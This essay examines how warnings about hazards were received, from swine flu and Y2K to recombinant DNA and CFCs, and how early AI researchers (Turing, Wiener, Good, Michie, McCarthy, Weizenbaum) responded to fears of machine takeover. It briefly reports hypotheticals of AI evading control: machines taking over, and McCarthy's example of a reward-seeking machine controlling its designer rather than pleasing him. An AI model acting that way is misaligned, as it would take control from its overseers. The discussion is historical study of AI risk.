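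Some entries support Cox. The list classes the flavouring monosodium glutamate as a real risk, although the Food and Drug Administration regards it as generally safe. But it leaves BSE among the undecided cases, long after people had died from it. The sorting therefore looks rough, and not always biased in favour of regulation. Hansen and Tickner admit it was partly subjective, and they published all 88 classifications so that others could redo the sorting.

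False positives, in which an agency regulates something harmless, might be rare because American and European agencies often have to weigh costs and benefits and defend their rules in court, so they seldom act quickly on an uncertain hazard. An agency that waits for overwhelming evidence will rarely issue a needless rule, even if most of the warnings it receives are false. The scarcity of needless rules is therefore weak evidence that warnings are usually right.

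### The harm that precautions can do

The best case against the precautionary principle holds even if false alarms are rare. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that strong versions of the principle give no guidance, because precautions create risks too. If a government bans an insecticide that might cause cancer, more people might catch malaria. The principle then seems to forbid both banning the insecticide and allowing it.

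Regulators sometimes handle conflicts between risks well. Nitrites protect cured meat from the bacterium that causes botulism, but they can also form carcinogens. In 1978 the US Department of Agriculture made producers use less nitrite and add a substance that blocks the harmful reaction. According to Hansen and Tickner, nearly all bacon was free of measurable amounts of these carcinogens within a year after a monitoring programme began.

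Nuclear power is a harder case because shutting down reactors may also cause deaths. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Japan shut down its reactors and burned more fossil fuel, which made electricity more expensive. The economists Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi estimated that people then used less energy in cold weather, and that more people died as a result than in the accident. In a 2019 paper, Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated that Germany's reactor closures caused about 1,100 additional deaths a year, mostly from air pollution by coal plants. Both results are estimates from statistical models. A count of false alarms would leave out such deaths, because the danger of a reactor accident is real.

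According to Hansen and Tickner, American utilities had already deferred 122 of 191 planned or unfinished reactors by late 1975, largely because borrowing had become expensive and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than expected. These deferrals weaken critics' further claim that public fear after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island ended the construction of American nuclear plants.

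Cambridge Network's *The perils of precaution*, a critique by the British group Scientific Alliance, argues that Hansen and Tickner left too many questions open. It mistakenly includes the MMR vaccine among these, but its point about genetically modified crops is stronger. In 2016 a large American review found no substantiated evidence that food from these crops was riskier to eat than other food. If regulators require strong proof of safety, a harmless product could remain under suspicion indefinitely. When Hansen and Tickner wrote, the International Agency for Research on Cancer had put only one substance in its "probably not carcinogenic" category.

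The MMR scare also shows that a false alarm can hurt people even when institutions reject it. Health agencies kept recommending the vaccine after a small 1998 study suggested a link with autism, and large studies later found none. But many British parents stopped giving their children the vaccine. A measles outbreak around Swansea in 2012–13 had more than a thousand reported cases.

The European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?* attributes opposition to the precautionary principle partly to businesses that fear short-term costs and partly to scientists who ask for very strong evidence. This may be true of many opponents, but it does not answer Sunstein's objection.

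### Swine flu in 1976

In January 1976, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain of influenza, and one died. The strain resembled the one that had killed 40–50 million people in 1918–19. Every new strain experts knew of had caused a major epidemic. They also knew that a new strain often infected a few people at the end of one flu season and then spread widely in the next.

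Most advisers to the Center for Disease Control (CDC) wanted to vaccinate the whole population as soon as possible. One suggested making the vaccine but storing it until there were clearer signs of a pandemic. By some accounts, the CDC's director and a few advisers rejected this idea during a coffee break because they thought distribution would take too long. In the 1957 pandemic, only about a quarter of the doses had reached patients before massive outbreaks began.

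President Ford asked Congress for $135 million for the vaccination programme. The 1968 pandemic had killed about 33,000 Americans and cost an estimated $3.9 billion. If vaccination could prevent half of such a loss, the programme would have been worth its budget even if the chance of a pandemic was only 7%, leaving side effects aside.

The pandemic never came. The CDC suspended the programme in December, after about 40 million people had received the vaccine. It had received reports of 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disorder, six of them fatal. The disorder was at least five times as common among vaccinated people as among unvaccinated people. The government spent over $100 million on the programme and probably a similar amount on more than 4,100 lawsuits.

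Hansen and Tickner argue that the decision was not obviously wrong, even in hindsight. I agree about the decision to make the vaccine. A government that acts on every 10% chance of a pandemic should expect no pandemic nine times out of ten. But officials had reasons to reconsider before they started vaccinating people. British researchers had given the virus to six volunteers, and only four developed symptoms, all minor. Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg, who investigated the affair for the government in 1978, criticised officials for combining the decision to produce the vaccine with the decision to use it.

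### Famine and self-replicating machines

Some forecasts of the late 1960s were much more confident than the warning about swine flu. In *Famine 1975!* (1967), the agronomist William Paddock and his brother Paul, a retired diplomat, argued that the United States would soon have to choose which hungry countries to save, and that India was beyond help. Paul Ehrlich, a Stanford biologist, wrote in *The Population Bomb* (1968) that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s, whatever anyone did.

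Famines did kill people in the 1970s, in Bangladesh and Ethiopia for example, but far fewer than that. India's wheat harvest grew from about 12 million tonnes in 1965 to 20 million in 1970, as farmers adopted high-yielding varieties from Norman Borlaug's breeding programme in Mexico.

Ehrlich could hardly claim that his warning had prevented the disaster, because he had written that no crash programme could do so. Borlaug had also started his work in Mexico in 1944, long before the warning. President Johnson's science advisers judged the problem better in *The World Food Problem* (1967), where they said that the shortage was grave but that an unprecedented effort could overcome it.

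Fear of overpopulation also contributed to serious abuses. In 1976–77, the Indian government sterilised about eight million people, many under coercion. Foreign donors who feared overpopulation had encouraged India to reduce its birth rate. But India had run a family planning programme since 1952 and had its own political reasons for the campaign, so Ehrlich and the Paddocks were not mainly responsible.

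Warnings about self-replicating nanotechnology are harder to judge. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer Eric Drexler imagined microscopic machines that could build things molecule by molecule, including copies of themselves. If one machine took a thousand seconds to copy itself, and every copy did the same, there would be about 69 billion after ten hours. Drexler warned that if such machines escaped and could feed on ordinary matter, they might destroy all life, a scenario that became known as "grey goo".

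The chemist Richard Smalley disputed Eric Drexler's warning about runaway self-replicating machines, arguing that no machine could control individual atoms in the way Drexler needed. In 2003 the British government asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to examine nanotechnology as a whole. Their 2004 report, *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies*, found no evidence in the scientific literature that such machines were possible. The academies were more concerned about manufactured nanoparticles, and recommended that regulators assess these as new chemicals, even if the same substance was already on sale in a coarser form. Drexler argued that year that nanoscale factories would not need free-living replicators, so a runaway accident was unlikely, though someone might build such machines deliberately.

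Nobody has built such a machine so far, so the panel's judgement looks sound, although another twenty years without one cannot prove that they are impossible. Besides rejecting the most frightening claim about nanotechnology, the panel looked for more ordinary hazards, and its concern about particles has also gained support. In 2008, researchers found that long carbon nanotubes caused asbestos-like inflammation in mice.

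### The year-2000 bug

Programmers had often stored years as two digits to save memory, so a computer could treat 2000 as 1900. A program calculating the age of someone born in 1960 might subtract 60 from 0 and get −60. In *What Really Happened in Y2K?*, Thomas (2017) recalls fears that the power would go out, the water supply would fail and bank records would vanish.

The year 2000 began with only scattered computer failures. Quiggin (2017) argues in *The Y2K scare* that most of the hundreds of billions of dollars spent on preparations was unproductive or at least misdirected. In Times Higher Education's *Time to speak up against the doom merchants*, the computer scientist Anthony Finkelstein regrets that academics who knew the danger was exaggerated did not say so more clearly.

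Countries such as Italy, which started their Y2K repairs late and spent much less on them, also had few serious problems. This is some evidence that the heavy spenders wasted money, but the comparison is imperfect because late starters benefited from other people's repairs and from luck. According to Umpleby, organisations that began early quickly shared what they had learned with the rest of the world. Many others shut down vulnerable equipment during the changeover. Umpleby also says the danger from computer chips inside other machines was smaller than people had originally thought.

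Some errors survived the repairs. In Sheffield, a hospital computer miscalculated the ages of more than 150 pregnant women and gave them the wrong risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. Programmers had probably fixed many similar errors in time. The bug in record-keeping software was probably a real danger that institutions dealt with, while the predictions of general collapse were probably a false alarm.

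After Y2K, hardly anyone tried to work out whether the warnings had been a false alarm or the preparations had prevented serious failures. In a report on the US Air Force's preparations, the National Academies blame this on the uneventful New Year, which led many people to dismiss Y2K as a hoax.

### The pause on recombinant DNA

Institutions have also acted early on warnings whose importance was easier to see at the time. According to PreventionWeb, five stories in the 2013 volume show the benefits of a quick response. Two of the best-known examples come from genetics and atmospheric chemistry.

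In 1971 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus could cause tumours in rodents, and a colleague, Robert Pollack, worried that the altered bacteria might escape and infect people. Berg postponed the experiment. By 1973, a new technique had made it much easier to join DNA from different species, and scientists at a conference asked the US National Academy of Sciences to look into the danger.

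In July 1974 Berg, who led the academy's committee, and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off experiments that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and experiments that would put DNA from animal viruses into bacteria. As far as anyone knows, scientists complied.

In February 1975, about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most recombinant DNA research could resume if the precautions matched the estimated risk. Riskier experiments would need sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. In June 1976, the US National Institutes of Health turned this advice into rules for the research it funded. The pause had begun about one year after the 1973 conference, and the official rules came about three years after it.

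However, Asilomar may have been a false alarm. Recombinant bacteria have not caused the epidemics that people feared, and the Institutes began relaxing the rules within a few years, as experiments suggested that the risk was low. James Watson, who had signed the letter, came to regard the pause as a mistake. The precautions might have prevented an accident, but this is less likely given that research continued under much looser rules without causing such epidemics.

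Even so, the pause caused little disruption. It lasted less than a year, applied only to certain experiments, and gave scientists time to design safer ones. Because the rules were easy to loosen, making them too strict would have done little harm. The participants had also made their task easier by concentrating on accidents and mostly leaving aside biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes.

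### From the ozone paper to the Montreal Protocol

In June 1974, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland explained in *Nature* how the CFCs in spray cans and refrigerators could destroy the ozone layer. CFCs are so stable that they drift up into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine. A chlorine atom then destroys ozone in two steps:

- Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂
- ClO + O → Cl + O₂

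A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, then loses it to a free oxygen atom. The chlorine can then react again, so a single chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. With less ozone, more ultraviolet light would reach the ground and cause more skin cancer.

The European Environment Agency dates the first clear warning that CFCs could damage the ozone layer to 1974, though it notes that some people think scientists missed earlier clues. Manufacturers disputed the theory, but the National Academy of Sciences largely supported it in 1976. The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978. Other uses continued to grow, and in the early 1980s a new American administration showed little interest in further restrictions.

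In May 1985, Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their station had fallen by more than a third since the 1970s. Nobody had predicted a loss on that scale. In September 1987, 24 countries signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. Later amendments replaced the cut with a complete phase-out, and every member of the United Nations eventually joined the protocol.

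The first national ban came four years after the warning, and the treaty came thirteen years after it. Some people will still get skin cancer because of the delay. But slides from the Collaborative on Health and the Environment (2013) cite a United Nations estimate that action from 1987 onwards avoided 20 million skin cancers and 130 million cases of cataract.

The evidence that the warning about CFCs was justified is much stronger than the evidence for the year-2000 bug, although neither disaster happened. Atmospheric scientists can measure both chlorine and ozone in the stratosphere, and they understand the reaction that connects them. In 2009, Paul Newman and colleagues at NASA and elsewhere used a model to estimate that about two-thirds of the world's ozone would have disappeared by 2065 if CFC production had kept growing.

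### Why action came early

Both warnings came from small groups of experts who could explain the danger precisely. Berg's committee could name the experiments to postpone, and most of the people able to do them read the same journals. Molina and Rowland could identify the chemicals responsible, and a few large companies made most of them.

There were also alternatives. Geneticists could use weakened bacteria, and the makers of spray cans could switch to other propellants or pumps. Replacements for CFCs in refrigerators were not ready in 1987, but the American manufacturer DuPont had said it could develop them within several years if regulation created a market. Governments that wait until a good substitute is on sale may wait a long time, because companies have little reason to develop one while the original is legal.

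The role of visible evidence is less clear. Scientists paused their recombinant DNA work without any sign that it had made anyone ill. The ozone hole alarmed the public, but Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, wrote in *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991) that the negotiators deliberately did not rely on it because scientists had not yet established its cause. The negotiators relied mostly on predictions from models.

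These conditions helped but do not guarantee early action. Only a few companies made the lead additive for petrol, and workers had already died from it when the Surgeon General held his conference. Oil refineries were using a substitute for asbestos decades before most governments banned it.

The interests of those who had to stop probably mattered more. The geneticists had raised the alarm themselves, and a pause delayed their work by only a few months. DuPont resisted limits on CFCs for years, but CFCs were a small part of its business, and it could hope to sell the replacements. The asbestos companies had no such prospect because their business depended on asbestos. Two successes are too few to prove this explanation, but it is a reason to ask early who would lose money if a warning were right.

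## How did AI researchers receive warnings about intelligent machines from 1950 to 1976?

The geneticists who paused their experiments in 1974 had warned about their own research. More than twenty years earlier, some of the founders of artificial intelligence had given similar warnings about their own field, though the machines that worried them did not yet exist.

In 1950 Alan Turing, the British mathematician who had worked out the theory behind the digital computer, published a paper on whether machines could think. He expected some people to object that the consequences would be too dreadful, so everyone had better hope machines couldn't think. Turing didn't think this objection needed refuting, and suggested consolation instead.

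In a 1951 lecture in Manchester, Alan Turing argued that thinking machines would soon outstrip people, and that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control". In a BBC radio talk that year, he added that even if people could keep the machines in their place by turning off the power at strategic moments, they ought to feel humbled as a species. He thought that if this danger came at all, it would almost certainly come within a thousand years, a forecast too vague to plan around. He said little about how machines would take control and proposed no precautions beyond turning off the power.

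### Wiener's warning and Samuel's refutation

Nine years later, Norbert Wiener worked out the danger in more detail. He was a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) attacked the common belief that nothing can come out of a machine except what someone has put in. He thought this belief led people to assume, wrongly, that they could always step in and change what a machine was doing.

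His main counterexample was a computer program that played draughts (checkers). It scored each possible move by adding up weighted factors, such as the number of pieces and how freely they could move. From time to time it stopped playing to review past games and adjusted the weights to fit the winning games. After 10 to 20 hours, it could beat its programmer.

Wiener thought people might lose control of such machines because they didn't know what the machines were doing. We may eventually be able to understand any machine we build, but a fast machine could finish its task long before we do. He compared the operator to a patient whose muscles work but who can't stand up because he can't feel the position of his limbs. Turing had mentioned turning off the power, but that only helps if people realize in time that they need to.

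Wiener also warned that a machine could do harm by following orders. A bottle factory programmed for maximum output might bankrupt its owner by making bottles he couldn't sell. A machine trained on war games might learn to win on points at the cost of everything its country cared about, including survival. Wiener compared such machines to the magic in fairy tales, which grants wishes literally. He wrote that anyone who used a machine too fast to interrupt had better be sure that its goal was "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

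Wiener also compared intelligent machines to slaves. He argued that complete obedience and complete intelligence do not go together, and that many clever Greek slaves must have dominated their less intelligent Roman masters. As machines became more capable, they might come to dominate people in the same way.

Arthur Samuel at IBM wrote the best-known draughts program of this kind, and he drew a very different lesson from it. *Science* printed Wiener's article in May and Samuel's refutation in September. A machine "does not possess a will", Samuel wrote in a passage reproduced in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, and apart from the occasional malfunction, it puts out only what people have put in. He argued that any intentions a machine seems to have are the programmer's own, or subsidiary ones that follow from the programmer's rules. In his view, anyone who disagreed had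 to believe either in magic or that human will was an illusion and people were as mechanical as machines.

Samuel's argument is a good answer to the comparison with slaves, since a Greek slave had wishes of his own before anyone bought him, and Wiener did not explain where a machine would get any. But it doesn't address the bottle factory, where the only intention is the owner's order, and that order ruins him. Samuel's "subsidiary intentions" could even make things worse, since a machine ordered to make as many bottles as possible might form one to buy up all the glass in the region. Knowing whose intentions a machine is following also doesn't help an operator who can't keep up with it.

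Wiener and Samuel's disagreement about originality was partly about words. Samuel had written every rule by which his program learned, but he could not have predicted which weights it would settle on, and he lost to it. One can describe this as getting out only what he had put in, but he didn't know what he would get. In *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, Michie (1973) credited Samuel's own program with helping to discredit the cruder versions of the doctrine that a machine gives out only what was put in. Few AI researchers would have minded having to choose between believing in magic and believing that people are mechanical, since their work assumed that a mechanism could think.

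Samuel did not change his mind. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) wrote that AI was "neither a myth nor a threat to man". A 1960 newspaper headline, shown in Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist*, had already reported that IBM's experts saw no threat of electronic brains taking over. Two decades later, in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel (1981) wrote that Wiener had developed "an almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation". He thought the good that computers had done showed these fears to be largely unjustified.

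Twenty uneventful years were weak evidence against Wiener's warnings, though, because his worst cases involved machines that learned for themselves and controlled something as important as a war. Samuel also pointed out that Wiener had been complacent in 1952, partly because Wiener wrongly thought computers would always be severely limited.

By 1964 the fear was familiar enough for *Fortune*, an American business magazine, to print a long article about it. *Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964) began with the sorcerer's apprentice and Frankenstein's monster. In *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, an interview with U.S. News & World Report that February, Wiener said the danger was mainly intellectual laziness, and that robots would take over only if people left every decision to them. He thought some people were already trying to do this with nuclear war, and wanted systems that would tell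 commanders when not to push the button.

The same magazine asked Robert Fano, who directed MIT's largest computing project, about stopping the technology before it was too late. Fano said this would be like trying to keep a river from reaching the sea, and that people could only build dams to control the flow. He also compared the computer to a knife, dangerous only in irresponsible hands. That comparison suits an ordinary calculating program better than a learning one, which can carry out its user's wishes in ways the user did not choose.

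### Good's ultraintelligent machine

The statistician I. J. Good had worked with Turing to break German codes during the war. In a 1965 paper, he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that could far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. He reasoned that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design still better ones, causing an intelligence explosion that would leave human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

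Good did not explain how to make a machine docile. Most of his paper was about how one might build an ultraintelligent machine, and he wanted people to do so soon, because he thought human survival depended on it. He mentioned only briefly that the human race might become redundant.

He also expected all this quite soon. *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (Muehlhauser, 2016) traces how Good's predictions changed. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take twenty years, with a range of about 13 to 30. In 1962 he expected the explosion in 1978, at a cost of around $500 million, give or take a factor of ten. By 1970 he had moved his central date sixteen years later, expecting an ultraintelligent machine in about 1994, plus or minus ten years.

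### What the pioneers predicted

Other researchers were just as hopeful about human-level AI, meaning AI that can do about everything a person can do intellectually. Many thought that chess was the core of intelligent behaviour, and that a program that played it well would have captured the principles behind everything else. Some also expected psychologists to find out within a few years how people think. Muehlhauser's collection shows that the best-known forecasts came from Good, Marvin Minsky of MIT, and Herbert Simon, who had helped write some of the first AI programs.

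| Forecaster | Year | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon | 1957 | A computer will be world chess champion within ten years | A computer beat the champion in 1997 |
| Simon | 1960 | Machines will be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years | Wrong |
| Minsky | 1961 | Machines may surpass us in general intelligence within our lifetime | Not in Minsky's own, which ended in 2016 |
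| Good | 1962 | An intelligence explosion in 1978 | Wrong |
| Minsky | 1967 | The problem of AI will be substantially solved within a generation | Wrong on any ordinary reading |
| Minsky (disputed) | 1970 | A machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years | Wrong, if he said it |

Muehlhauser read the originals and concluded that people commonly exaggerate some of these forecasts. He doubts that Simon's 1960 prediction was about human-level AI, although it sounds that way, because in the same passage Simon listed jobs that people would keep, such as operating earth-moving equipment and dealing with customers face to face.

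This may be too generous to Simon. He wrote that machines would be technologically capable of any human work, and that people would keep some of it for economic reasons. He was applying the idea of comparative advantage, which holds that it can be profitable to give workers the jobs where their disadvantage is smallest, even if machines could do every job better. In context, he predicted less unemployment than the famous sentence suggests, but not necessarily less capable machines.

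The case for doubting the 1970 quotation is much stronger. It comes from a *Life* magazine article in which Brad Darrach wrote that Minsky had told him a machine would soon read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics. According to Darrach, Minsky said it would reach genius level within a few months, and a few months after that its powers would be "incalculable". Minsky denied saying this and wrote a long rebuttal. Darrach also misspelled the name of the robot he was writing about, called Alan Turing "Ronald", and claimed that a machine was fit to explore the moon for months when it could barely get down a straight corridor.

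Minsky later said that he had agreed with his colleague John McCarthy, who thought that an intelligent system would take between four and four hundred years. But the earliest record Muehlhauser could find of Minsky endorsing this range is from 1981, when cautious forecasts had become more accepted. Even without the evidence from *Life*, Minsky's written forecast of 1967 shows that he was optimistic.

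Some contemporaries were more careful. The psychologist J. C. R. Licklider reported in 1960 that an Air Force study group expected machines to do little militarily important thinking on their own before 1980. He hoped people and computers would think in partnership for about 15 years, but added that this period could last 10 years or 500. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked the whole AI research programme. Muehlhauser guesses that he himself would have found Dreyfus persuasive at the time.

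### The poll of 1972

Famous forecasts are a poor guide to what a profession thinks, because cautious people are less quotable. The one better source for this period is a 1972 survey in which 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI answered questions about its future. Michie published some of the results in *Nature* in February 1973.

Of the respondents, 27% expected computers to show intelligence at the level of an adult human within 20 years, 32% expected it in 20 to 50 years, and 42% expected it later than that. *Michie and overoptimism* (Grace, 2015) points out that the median answer was fifty years, further away than in almost all surveys since. The median may overstate how long respondents expected to wait, because there were apparently only five options, and someone who expected 35 years might have rounded up. Even so, most of them did not share the optimism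 of Simon or Good. Human-level AI had not arrived by 2022, fifty years after the poll, so about 59% of the respondents were too optimistic.

They also answered a question about the risk that intelligent machines would eventually take over human affairs. According to Michie, about half of those who replied considered the risk "negligible", most of the rest called it "substantial", and a few called it "overwhelming". Most respondents also expected success in AI to enhance human intellectual and cultural life rather than cause it to wither.

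The poll does not show how likely respondents thought a takeover was. Nobody asked them for a probability, and "substantial" is as vague as Fermi's "remote possibility". The takeover question also gave no date, so someone who chose "substantial" may have been thinking of the distant future. Michie did not report how many people skipped it. AI Impacts (2015) adds that he wrote very little about the method and that it is unclear whether he ran the poll himself. He probably did, because Powell found in *The ‘artificial intelligentsia’ and its discontents* (2023) that he had given the same questionnaire to people at a small conference in Italy in June 1972.

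Despite these flaws, the poll makes it hard to argue that experts had considered a takeover and agreed to dismiss it. About half of the specialists who answered thought the risk was more than negligible, and readers of *Nature* could have known this. The absence of official precautions did not reflect these specialists' opinion.

### Lighthill and the end of the optimism

While Michie was collecting these opinions, the British government was deciding whether to keep funding his research. The Science Research Council had asked James Lighthill, an applied mathematician at Cambridge, to assess the field. Lighthill submitted his report in 1972, and the council published it in 1973. He wanted money for industrial and biomedical uses of computers instead of "building robots", and he was especially critical of Michie's work at Edinburgh.

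One of Lighthill's main reasons was the combinatorial explosion, the way the number of possibilities multiplies as a problem grows. If a game allows 30 moves at each turn, a program that looks two moves ahead must consider 900 sequences, and one that looks six moves ahead must consider 729 million. Early AI programs often worked by searching through possibilities like these, so they did well on small demonstrations and failed on realistic problems.

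Michie agreed that this was the field's main obstacle, and illustrated it with a puzzle of McCarthy's. Two opposite corners are cut off a chessboard, and the player tries to cover the remaining 62 squares with 31 dominoes. A program that tries one arrangement after another will never finish on a large enough board. A person may notice that the task is impossible, because the missing corners are the same colour and every domino covers one black square and one white. Michie conceded that nobody had yet written a program that could invent this kind of shortcut.

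According to one account that Muehlhauser quotes, Britain ended support for AI research at all but two universities on the basis of Lighthill's report. American military funding for the field also fell around the same time. But 1973 may not have been the turning point. An American committee had already found in 1966 that there was no general machine translation of scientific text and none in prospect. That finding ended government funding for machine translation. The AI researcher Nils Nilsson, however, remembered 1975 to 1985 as boom years, with heavy funding for programs that each had a single commercial use.

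Researchers did become more careful about what they promised. After about 1973, few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility. When enthusiasm returned in the early 1980s, some older researchers warned younger colleagues against overclaiming. The field had reason to protect its reputation. In 1976, the AI researcher Drew McDermott wrote that AI had always been on the border of "crackpottery".

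This caution probably also made it harder to voice warnings. Anyone warning about an ultraintelligent machine had to treat it as a real prospect, and claims of that kind had embarrassed the field. The evidence for this is mostly indirect, but Muehlhauser knows of no other survey of experts on the arrival of human-level AI until 2005, which suggests that for about thirty years hardly anyone thought the question worth asking.

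### The meeting at Villa Serbelloni

Michie first used his questionnaire at a conference meant to discuss the dangers directly. According to Powell, who reconstructed the conference from archives, Michie spent almost two years persuading the Rockefeller Foundation to host it at Villa Serbelloni, on Lake Como, from 11 to 15 June 1972. He had first called it "The Social Responsibility of the Machine Intelligence Worker", but by the time it took place the title referred to "social implications" instead.

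The ten official participants included Michie, McCarthy (who had coined the term "artificial intelligence"), Cordell Green of Stanford, the logician John Alan Robinson, two researchers from Xerox, and others from IBM and Mitsubishi Electric. The only one from outside the field was Lord Balfour of Burleigh, a director of the Bank of Scotland, who came as a "lay assessor". Michie's wife Jean, a psychologist, also attended, but the villa's director classed her with the other wives as a "non-conferee". The villa's director thought the group badly needed anthropologists, political scientists and philosophers.

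Michie had at least given them a paper by someone with broader interests, the psychologist Richard Gregory. Gregory argued that the worst effects of an invention are often ones nobody is looking for. Horse-drawn buses, for example, had led builders to put up poor housing in valleys that were hard to drain, and the people who lived there fell ill. He thought the most important questions about intelligent machines were moral ones, such as whether a machine should act as a judge, and that nobody could settle these by adding up outcomes.

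Green's outline of the discussion lists these risks:

- people losing their freedom as they hand decisions over to machines
- people losing control of systems too complex to understand
- automatic networks that run cities without regard for human values
- computer aids for "political megalomaniacs"
- democratic governments using better surveillance and persuasion to tyrannise their citizens
- cut-throat international competition in machine intelligence

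The list was good for 1972, and several of its items have since become ordinary political issues. Michie developed the point about cities in *Nature*, warning that residents could come to depend on systems that nobody fully understood or controlled. Wiener had made a similar argument in 1960. The group also suggested audits of computer programs, state monitoring of access to large databases, and research on programs that could explain other programs. Most of these remedies required more computer science, and none would have restricted the group's own research.

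The participants ended by signing a joint statement. In it, they acknowledged that developments in computing and automation were having "increasingly important social consequences", but said that machine intelligence needed more time to develop to any significant degree. They did not call for any action.

### Was it really too early?

Powell argues that it was disingenuous to claim that 1972 was "too early to speculate". The participants had spent five days speculating. They had filled in forecasts, named specific dangers and debated whether people might merge with computers. Powell thinks they put off action because Michie needed to defend his funding against Lighthill and McCarthy was confident that AI itself would solve the problems.

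The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden attributed the phrase to McCarthy in a 2016 book, where she also wrote that he had refused to attend. Powell found that he did attend, as an expert speaker, so Boden's account is not a reliable guide to his words. McCarthy's comments to Michie that April about the position he planned to take are a safer guide.

McCarthy thought human-level AI was probably possible but depended on discoveries nobody had made, and that it could take five years or five hundred. He believed policy could wait, because people who understood such a machine well enough to build it would also know much more about its consequences, and could ask the machine for advice. He saw a danger in machines that improved themselves in ways their builders didn't understand. If someone programmed a machine to get its designer to press a reward button, it might find controlling the designer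 easier than pleasing him. But he considered the existing attempts too primitive to be dangerous, and doubted the conference would be much use.

McCarthy's view was about policy rather than speculation, and someone can consistently name a danger and think it too early to regulate. He also expressed this view privately, before the meeting, to a colleague who was sympathetic to the subject, and he was still telling reporters "five to 500 years" in 1977. He was therefore probably sincere, whatever one thinks of his reasoning.

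The evidence about funding concerns Michie more than the other participants. In April 1971 he described the conference to the Rockefeller Foundation entirely in terms of threats, such as unemployment and military dangers. By June 1972 the group was also listing benefits, including computer aids for artists and a better education for everyone. Lighthill's investigation came between the two, and Michie knew that Lighthill's report was likely to hurt him. Powell says only that the investigation might have influenced Michie, and that historians would need to do more research to explain each participant's motives.

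Michie doesn't seem to have wanted to bury the subject. He later asked for £4,000 for a two-year study and tried to hold another conference in Greece in 1974, 1975 and 1976. He invited a historian and a Labour politician, and proposed a university course. Balfour had warned him that there "seemed rather little support" among the others, and the Greek conference never took place. So the group as a whole was inconsistent, and some members had an interest in delay, but "disingenuous" is too strong for what the documents show.

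The bigger problem was that the group did not decide how anyone would know when to stop waiting. McCarthy's forecast allowed for human-level AI within five years, whereas Britain had taken 33 years to issue its first rules on asbestos dust. McCarthy's plan to ask an intelligent machine for advice would work only if people could already trust its answers, which Wiener had doubted. The geneticists at Asilomar could also have said that they needed to know more, but unlike the researchers at Villa Serbelloni, they had identified particular experiments to postpone until they did.

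### Weizenbaum and his reviewers

Joseph Weizenbaum, a professor of computing at MIT, attacked his colleagues much more openly. In the 1960s, he wrote ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist, mostly by turning people's statements back into questions. He was disturbed that users confided in it and that some psychiatrists thought programs like it could treat patients. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he condemned AI researchers, whom he called the "artificial intelligentsia", for failing to question what their work was doing to humanity.

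Weizenbaum argued that people should never give a computer certain tasks, such as judging a defendant or caring for a patient, even if it could perform them. His main worry was not that machines would seize control. He recalled McCarthy asking what a judge knows that we cannot tell a computer, and thought it obscene even to ask. Samuel could have accepted every fact in this argument, because a machine with no will of its own can still do a job that should be left to a person.

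Reviews of Weizenbaum's book were hostile. McCarthy called it moralistic and incoherent, and worried that such vehement and vague moralising would invite authoritarian abuse. Michie, who believed that science and technology did more good than harm, accused Weizenbaum of "demagogy". Weizenbaum had given them grounds for complaint, because he considered some questions obscene, which made them hard to discuss with him.

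But they disagreed less about the dangers than the reviews suggest. Powell points out that Weizenbaum and the Serbelloni group both worried about programs that nobody understood, unforeseen side effects, and how intelligent machines would change people's image of themselves. Michie had put an earlier article by Weizenbaum on the conference's reading list. Historians have often portrayed Weizenbaum as the only dissenter in a profession that ignored such questions, which is unfair to Michie in particular.

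AI researchers therefore knew about the concern long before 1976. Samuel denied that there was a danger, and about half of those who answered Michie's question thought it negligible. But McCarthy and the others who signed the Serbelloni statement postponed the question, which was harder to argue with than Samuel's denial. A critic could show that Samuel had overlooked the bottle factory, but "not yet" was a reasonable answer in 1972. The group set no date or test for deciding when it would stop being reasonable.

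## Why were leading AI researchers unworried in 2009, and what changed?

After 1976, most of the people who kept warning about intelligent machines worked outside academic AI or on its margins. Vernor Vinge taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University but was known mostly for his science fiction. His 1993 essay took up Good's idea of an intelligence explosion and popularised the name "singularity" for it. He wrote that he would be surprised if the singularity came before 2005 or after 2030, and that humanity might become extinct if people could neither prevent nor confine it. Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, reached a bigger audience in 2000 with a magazine article about the dangers of robots, genetic engineering and nanotechnology. He suggested that governments restrict such technologies worldwide.

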